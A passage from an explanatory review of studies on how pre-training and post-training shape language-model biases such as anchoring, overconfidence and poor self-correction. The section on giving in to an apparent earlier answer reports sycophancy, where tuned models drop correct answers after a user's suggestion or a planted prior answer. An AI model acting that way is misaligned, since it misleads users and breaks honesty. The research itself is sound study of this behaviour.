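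The anchors moved both base models in the expected direction. The two shifts add up to 0.246 for base Qwen and 0.343 for tuned Qwen, compared with 0.077 for base Llama and 0.086 for tuned Llama. The difference between the families was larger than the effect of tuning in either one, which is consistent with the exchange experiment.

Owusu and colleagues also traced the internal connections that carry the anchor's influence. Tuning left them in roughly the same layers but changed which ones mattered most. A small set of connections that accounted for anchoring in the base model did so less reliably in the tuned model, and vice versa. Post-training seems to have reorganised an existing tendency in these models rather than created a new one.

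Training may also affect anchoring by changing a model's confidence. In earlier work, Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, and that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Training that makes a model more confident could therefore make it less susceptible to irrelevant numbers without improving its judgement.

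Instruction tuning can also weaken a bias. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) measured how strongly a family of open models favoured an answer because of its position in the list. All the models favoured the first option, but the instruction-tuned models did so less than their base versions.

### Giving in to an apparent earlier answer

None of those anchors came from the model itself. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong answer in the prompt as if the model had already given it, then asked the question. They also tested six other cues, including a user's suggestion, a distracting fact and examples with wrong answers. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without the cue switched to the cue's answer.

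Four of the five base models rarely switched. Across all the cues, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times, compared with about 5,950 for its instruction-tuned version. For OLMo 2 7B, the numbers were 280 and about 7,150. Gupta and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training. The share of known answers it abandoned rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. When the cue was its own apparent answer, the final version switched about 99% of the time.

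The OLMo 2 base model must have answered about 5,300 of the questions correctly without a cue, because its 280 switches were 5.3% of those correct answers. At least for this model, then, resistance to the cue is not just a failure to understand the questions.

A base model might still represent the cue internally without acting on it. To test this, the researchers took the prompts on which the tuned model had switched or resisted, and checked whether the base model's internal activity differed between the two groups. When the cue was an apparent earlier answer, the average AUROC was 0.51 in the base models, no better than chance, and 0.80 in the tuned models. When the cue was a user's suggestion, it was 0.70 in the base models, so some trace of that cue was already present before tuning.

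Qwen2.5 7B was the exception, with 5,580 switches in the base model and about 3,680 after tuning. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pre-training text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation, though they could not test it. If they are right, a base model can acquire the behavior of post-trained models by training on their output, which makes the effects of pre-training and post-training harder to separate.

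The effect of an earlier answer may also depend on post-training, which teaches a model to treat the assistant's words as its own. Pre-training does not specifically teach this. A base model could still predict that the speaker will be consistent, but four of the five tested here seldom did. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and had to answer with a single letter, so the results may not carry over to models that reason first.

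### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely shapes these biases, while Itzhak and colleagues emphasise pre-training. Both could be right, because they made different comparisons. Suppose two base models each have a bias score of 0, and after tuning one scores 0.6 and the other 0.3, whichever set of instructions they are tuned on. Researchers who compared each tuned model with its base would attribute all of the bias to tuning, while researchers who compared the tuned models with each other would attribute all of the difference between them to the base model. In this example, tuning is necessary for the bias, and the base model determines how strong it becomes.

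A bias's origin may also depend on how stable the bias is. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, gave Olmo 3 7B 4,442 open-ended requests, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They counted an answer as a bias if the model gave it in at least 20 of 30 attempts. They then asked for the same choice in 30 everyday settings, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias "deep" if the model usually gave the same answer again and "shallow" if the answer depended on the wording.

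Deep biases appeared in 9.8% of requests for the base model and 12.6% after full post-training, while shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. These biases are habits in choices that have no evidence to weigh and no wrong answer, so they are not confirmation bias. But the result suggests that a test with a single wording could exaggerate the role of post-training, because it would count many habits that disappear when someone rephrases the question.

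Even among the deepest biases, only 62.3% matched the base model's most common answer after supervised fine-tuning. More than a third had presumably changed during tuning, although the rate of deep biases stayed steady.

Vo and colleagues also argue that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones. Training the model on more varied answers reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But there were fewer deep biases to begin with, and the proportional reductions were almost the same (42% and 41%). Rewriting the model's general instructions did remove a smaller proportion of the deep biases (15%, compared with 23% of the shallow ones). The evidence that biases from pre-training resist later correction is therefore mixed.

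### Calibrated and biased at once

Zhu and colleagues found that a model's calibration tends to improve as pre-training goes on. A well-calibrated base model can still be biased, though, because calibration is an average over many answers and biases in opposite directions can cancel out.

Suppose a base model reads 50 arguments with believable conclusions and 50 with unbelievable ones, and gives each a 70% chance of being valid. If 25 of the believable arguments and 45 of the unbelievable ones are valid, then 70 of the 100 are valid and the model is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero. But it is clearly biased, because it overrates the believable arguments by 20 percentage points and underrates the unbelievable ones by the same amount.

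Pre-training can reward a model for predicting biased behavior. If the people in a set of conversations keep their first opinion 80% of the time after a good objection, a well-calibrated model will predict an 80% chance that they keep it. If the model later keeps its own first opinion just as often after good objections when it acts as an assistant, it will have copied their bias. This explains how a bias could come from human text, but it doesn't show that any particular bias did.

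### Looking for confirmation bias in a base model

None of these experiments shows whether a base model favours its own hypothesis when it seeks or weighs evidence. Jhaveri and colleagues tested only post-trained models on the number game. The game would be a poor test of most base models because it requires them to follow instructions for 45 rounds.

The adviser experiment would be easier to adapt. Researchers could write it as an ordinary transcript, with a few completed examples to set the format, and run it on OLMo's pre-training checkpoints. Varying who gave the first answer would help show whether the model sticks to one speaker's opinion or simply repeats an answer already in the transcript.

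Researchers would need to start with checkpoints that can already answer the questions, since a model that guesses will look unbiased. If such a checkpoint gave too much weight to advice that agreed with its first answer and too little to advice that disagreed, pre-training alone could produce confirmation bias. If the bias appeared only after supervised fine-tuning, researchers could repeat that stage with different examples and different base models, using full fine-tuning and several seeds, to see whether the bias varied with the examples or the base model.

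## Which training texts make a model sound sure?

Comparing base models can suggest that a bias came from pre-training, but it doesn't show which texts caused it. Pre-training text includes encyclopedias, arguments, advertisements, manuals and code, so "the model learned it from people" could mean several things. At least four explanations should be considered separately, because evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

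### Four explanations

People often write to defend a position they already hold. A legal brief or a newspaper column collects reasons for one conclusion. A model that learns to continue such texts may learn that supporting arguments usually follow an opinion, and then follow its own first answer with arguments for it.

Published text also seldom shows its author changing their mind. Writers fix the mistakes they notice in a draft, so readers see only the corrected version. Even a neutral encyclopedia article won't show that its author first got a date wrong. A model trained on finished text would therefore get few examples of someone withdrawing a claim.

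People may also use confident wording more often than hedged wording when they answer questions. A model trained on those answers would then pick up their confident tone. This could explain why a model sounds sure, but not why it gives too little weight to evidence.

Finally, a model may be right to be confident about facts that appear thousands of times in its training text, but be just as confident about facts it has rarely seen. Suppose it answers 900 questions about common facts and gets 95% right, then 100 about rare facts and gets 30% right. If it can't tell the two kinds apart and gives every answer a confidence of 0.885, its overall calibration is perfect, because 885 of the 1,000 answers are right. But its confidence in the rare facts is almost 60 percentage points too high.

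He and colleagues gave the human origin of training text as a reason to look for belief entrenchment, but did not test the connection.

### Stronger and weaker evidence

A resemblance between models and people is the weakest evidence that a behaviour comes from training data, because the same behaviour can have different causes. Counting patterns in the training text is better evidence, since a model is unlikely to learn from a pattern that isn't there. But the text contains a great many patterns, and counting them doesn't show which ones affected the model.

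Retrieval finds training documents that resemble a particular answer, but the model might have given that answer without them. Influence estimates go further, but they only approximate how training on a document would have changed the answer. The best evidence comes from training models on different versions of a corpus and comparing the results.

### Counting certain and hedged wording

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted how often twelve phrases appear in the Stack Exchange section of The Pile, a public pre-training corpus. Five were hedges, such as "I think" and "it could be", and seven expressed certainty, such as "I'm sure" and "it must be". Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer websites, so the researchers could count questions and answers separately. The table shows uses per million words, with and without the most common phrase of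 each kind.

| Phrases | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| All hedges | 222 | 436 |
| Hedges except "I think" | 60 | 134 |
| All certainty phrases | 280 | 104 |
| Certainty phrases except "I know" | 34 | 35 |

Hedges were about four times as common as certainty phrases in answers, whether or not the two most common phrases are counted. This is the opposite of what the third explanation predicts, at least on these websites.

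Zhou and colleagues emphasise that certainty phrases were more common in questions than in answers, but the phrase "I know" accounts for the entire difference. Someone asking for help might write "I know how to open the file, but I can't save it", which expresses no confidence in an answer.

Other phrases are also hard to interpret without context. In a sample, the researchers found 25 uses of "I think" in answers that politely gave an instruction or correction, such as "I think this should work for you". They also read 100 uses of "100%" outside computer code. Forty-four were in negative phrases such as "not always 100% reliable", and only three expressed complete certainty.

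Better counting rules can remove some of these errors. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words such as "perhaps" and "definitely" in models' explanations, but ignores a match if a negation appears in the three words before it. That rule would exclude "not definitely", but it would still count a "perhaps" that expresses politeness rather than doubt.

A larger problem is that at least 92% of answers contain none of the twelve phrases, since Zhou and colleagues found only about 79 uses per thousand answers. Some of those answers must contain other hedges, such as "probably", but many will just state the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that readers take the absence of such phrases as certainty. A model could therefore learn to sound sure from plain statements, even if explicit claims of certainty are rare. Testing this would require counting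 the plain statements and checking how many are right.

### Do models copy these patterns?

Zhou and colleagues also tested how such phrases affect a model's answers. They asked GPT-3 trivia questions and started its answers with phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "Maybe it's". Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after expressions of uncertainty and 40% after expressions of certainty. They tested five other models, including GPT-4, on one of these sets, and nearly all also did better after expressions of uncertainty.

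They suggest that the models were imitating their training text, where questions contain more expressions of certainty and answers contain more hedging. The counts give this only weak support. "I know" accounts for the overall difference in certainty phrases, but they did not test it as a prompt. They did test "It must be", which was nearly twice as common in answers as in questions. The experiment does show that wording affects accuracy, but there could be another reason for the effect.

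The frequency of percentages in training text could also help explain why models give round numbers as their confidence, but not why those numbers are high. Zhou and colleagues found large peaks at 50%, 95% and 100% in The Pile, and smaller ones at other round numbers. GPT-5.2's habit of giving 95 as its confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's of giving 100, would fit this pattern. But 50% is common in the text too, and small models that usually state near-maximum confidence can't be answering 50 very often.

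### Frequent facts and rare ones

Pre-training teaches a model to match the frequencies in its text. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes that this gives good calibration when the text is representative of the task. If it isn't, the model can be calibrated to the text and still be wrong about the world. For example, if 80% of the documents naming the inventor of some machine give the same wrong name, a model that has learned the text perfectly would give that name a probability of 0.8.

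*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested whether models' calibration on prompts containing two numbers varies with how much more often one number appears than the other in Dolma, a public corpus of 3 trillion tokens. A larger difference in frequency went with worse calibration in base models but better calibration in instruction-tuned ones.

This is some evidence that frequency matters and that post-training changes its effect. But the models' developers had not published their training data, so the study used Dolma as a stand-in. It also counted numbers rather than facts, so it doesn't show whether confidence spreads from common facts to rare ones. Testing that would require comparing a model's confidence in individual facts with how often each appeared in its training text.

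### Tracing stated confidence to documents

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (January 2026) tried to find out which training documents affect the confidence a model states. In their method, TracVC, they ask a model a question, then ask it for the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that its answer is correct.

It then searches the training data for two kinds of document. Content documents share words with the question and answer, while confidence documents share words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. The search keeps the ten best matches of each kind from the pre-training data and another ten of each from the post-training data. For a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, a content document might describe the escape, while a confidence document might be about a different topic but contain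 the word "confidence".

The next step estimates each document's influence by comparing gradients. A gradient shows how small changes to a model's numerical settings would make a text more or less probable. If g_d is the gradient for a training document and g_x is the gradient for the whole exchange with the model, then

influence = (g_d · g_x) / (|g_d| × |g_x|).

This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is close to 1 if training on the document would change the model in almost the same direction as training on the exchange, and close to 0 if the two directions are unrelated. To save computation, the researchers used only the gradients for the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model.

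Finally, TracVC compares every content document with every confidence document. With ten of each, that makes 100 comparisons per question. The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of comparisons in which the content document has more influence, divided by the number in which the confidence document does. A ratio above 1 means that content documents usually have more influence.

Xia and colleagues applied the method to 4,817 questions from five benchmarks. The table shows the ratios for three fully post-trained OLMo models. The last column gives the combined ratio as the share of comparisons in which the content document had more influence.

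| Model | Pre-training documents | Post-training documents | Both | Content ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |

OLMo 2 13B was therefore the only one of the three for which confidence documents usually had more influence. On the Alcatraz question, its most influential post-training document was unrelated, though its influence was only 0.029. The smaller models' most influential documents were relevant pre-training texts with scores above 0.2.

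Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial wording, but they tested one 13-billion-parameter model and two smaller ones, which is little evidence for a general claim about size.

They also used post-training documents to test versions of the models from different stages of post-training. Later stages raised the ratio for OLMo 7B and a Llama model, but not for the OLMo 2 models. The ratios generally stayed on the same side of 1 across stages, which the researchers take as a hint that pre-training matters more. Including the base models would test this more directly.

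### What the estimates can get wrong

The result for OLMo 2 13B depends on how influence is summarized. More than half of its single most influential documents were confidence documents from pre-training, which agrees with the ratio. But its content documents had a higher average influence than its confidence documents. This can happen when a few content documents have a very large influence. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have a higher average than three scores of 0.2, but are higher in only three of the nine pairwise comparisons.

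OLMo 7B has the opposite mismatch. More than half of its most influential documents were also confidence documents, but its ratio was above 1. Xia and colleagues warn against relying only on the most influential document and prefer the ratio because extreme scores affect it less. That is reasonable, but because the two measures disagree, the difference between 44% and 54% is hard to interpret.

A more serious concern is that the ratio may have little to do with confidence. When the researchers removed the stated confidence from the exchange and recalculated the influence scores, the combined ratio went from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo 2 13B, from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 1.17 for OLMo 7B. They describe this as evidence that the method is robust. But the stated confidence is only a few tokens in an exchange that also contains the question, the answer and the request for a probability.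 Since removing it makes almost no difference, the scores may mostly reflect a document's influence on the rest of the exchange.

The search also misses relevant documents that use different words, and it covers only part of the training data. For all three OLMo models, the pre-training documents came from an index of Dolma v1.7. OLMo 2 is a later generation, so it may never have seen some of the documents whose influence the researchers estimated. Even for documents it did see, such estimates can poorly predict how the model would change if developers retrained it without them.

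A low ratio wouldn't necessarily be bad, either. A model has to learn what a probability is and how people state one, and documents about confidence are a sensible place to learn it. To show that these documents cause overconfidence, a study would have to link the ratio to calibration. Xia and colleagues compared the ratio with accuracy instead, and found no significant correlation across benchmarks. OLMo 2 13B did have a higher ratio on questions it answered correctly, but the smaller models did not.

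### Learning to correct mistakes

If published text rarely showed people noticing mistakes, a base model should have difficulty with self-correction. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint a problem and flawed reasoning about it, usually added "Wait,", and let the model continue. The flawed reasoning came either from the model itself or from other sources.

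Even early checkpoints corrected some errors. After only 198 billion tokens of training, the 7-billion-parameter model continued one problem with "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." Checkpoints corrected at least one error from another source in 231 of the 240 checkpoint-task pairs, and at least one of their own errors in 154.

Those counts require only one success among hundreds of questions. The second figure, 64.2%, is the share of combinations with at least one success, although Essential AI's researchers also describe it as the share of attempts that succeeded. The trend over training is more informative. Accuracy on errors from other sources rose fairly steadily with pre-training compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. On the models' own errors, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.69. This test was harder by design because it included only questions that every checkpoint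 of the same size had got wrong.

Some of the improvement probably came from better problem-solving, since a model can ignore the flawed reasoning and start again. But later checkpoints also explicitly pointed out errors more often, including their own. They evidently learned something about correction from ordinary pre-training text, though the researchers don't identify which texts were responsible.

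Base models rarely reflect on their own answers without a prompt. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous self-reflection in only about 0.6% of a pre-trained model's answers to a set of math problems. This fits the idea that people seldom publish their corrections, although the study did not count corrections in the training text.

### Corrections in post-training data

Post-training data may reinforce models' habit of leaving their mistakes uncorrected. *Self-Correction Bench* counted possible correction markers, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", in public post-training datasets. In five datasets of ordinary assistant responses, the median example had no markers, and 95% of examples had at most one. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Some of this difference arises because reasoning traces are much longer, and "But" often has nothing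 to do with correcting a mistake.

The study's stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces shrank its blind spot for its own errors by 76%, from an average of 0.90 to 0.22 across three sets of problems. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a general habit. A further comparison suggested that the corrections in the traces accounted for much of the improvement, but not necessarily all.

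Fine-tuning may teach a model to correct itself only if its pre-training data already included some examples of correction. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) trained models to predict the sequence of amino acids in a peptide and to mark possible errors with a special token. Models pre-trained on errors and corrections learned to use the token, while models given them only during fine-tuning never did. Raising the share of errors in pre-training from 60% to 90% increased the token's use from 2.3% to 4.46%. Unlike ordinary peptide data, Llama's pre-training text must have included many examples of people correcting themselves, which could explain why fine-tuning was enough for Llama.

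Corrections can also help during language pre-training. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial school math problems, some with mistakes that were immediately corrected. These models reasoned more accurately than models trained on the same amount of error-free text.

All of these results concern mistakes on questions with a clear right answer. A model that writes "Wait" after an arithmetic slip may still defend a doubtful opinion. Training on many corrections may also make a model abandon correct answers. The studies measured correction or accuracy, but not whether confidence became better calibrated.

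### An experiment on revised opinions

Researchers can measure calibration in a controlled pre-training experiment. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on text generated by artificial grammars, with or without labels describing how each text was produced. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell during training in both cases, and the labels made no significant difference. A similar experiment with opinions would be more complicated, because the texts would have to differ only in whether people changed their minds.

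One way to do this is to write two versions of each passage. In both, someone states an opinion and hears a good objection, but they give up the opinion in one version and keep it in the other. The topic, facts, length and tone stay the same. Researchers could then build three corpora in which, say, 0%, 5% and 20% of all texts show someone changing their mind, and train an identical model on each.

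Every corpus should also contain the same number of passages in which someone hears a bad objection and ignores it. Otherwise, a model could learn to give in to any objection, as Gemma often did when the adviser was no better than chance.

Real text would be a useful check on these artificial passages. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) used a language model to find passages showing particular reasoning behaviours in two collections of mathematical web pages. It then built one training set rich in those behaviours and another with as few of them as possible. The same method could sort discussions by whether a participant changed their mind. The resulting sets would be more realistic but less well matched to each other, since people who change their minds in public may write about different subjects from those who don't.

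All the models should then go through identical post-training. Otherwise, differences in the instruction data, or a reward model that favours confident wording, could hide the effect of the pre-training text. Testing the models before and after post-training would show whether it removes the effect or makes it more apparent.

Each corpus also needs several runs with different random seeds. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found significant differences in calibration between three seeds of the same fine-tuning procedure. With five seeds for each of the three corpora, the experiment would take 15 pre-training runs. That is practical only for small models, but the models must still be able to answer the test questions.

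The tests should measure how models handle evidence as well as how confident they are. The adviser experiment would work well for the first, and the Brier score and AUROC on separate questions with known answers could measure the second. If training text with more changes of mind made models respond better to good advice without improving their calibration, it would have affected only how they use evidence. If it also made them respond more to worthless advice, they would only have learned to follow advice regardless of its quality.

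Testing the other explanations requires different changes to the corpus. To test tone, researchers could keep every argument the same and replace "I think it's Paris" with "It's Paris" in a share of the texts. To test the effect of frequent facts, they could insert invented facts and control how often each one appears. For example, every corpus could mention the same 1,000 rare facts once each, while one corpus also mentions 10,000 other facts hundreds of times each. If the model trained on that corpus is more confident about the rare facts but no more accurate, confidence has spread from the common facts to the rare ones.
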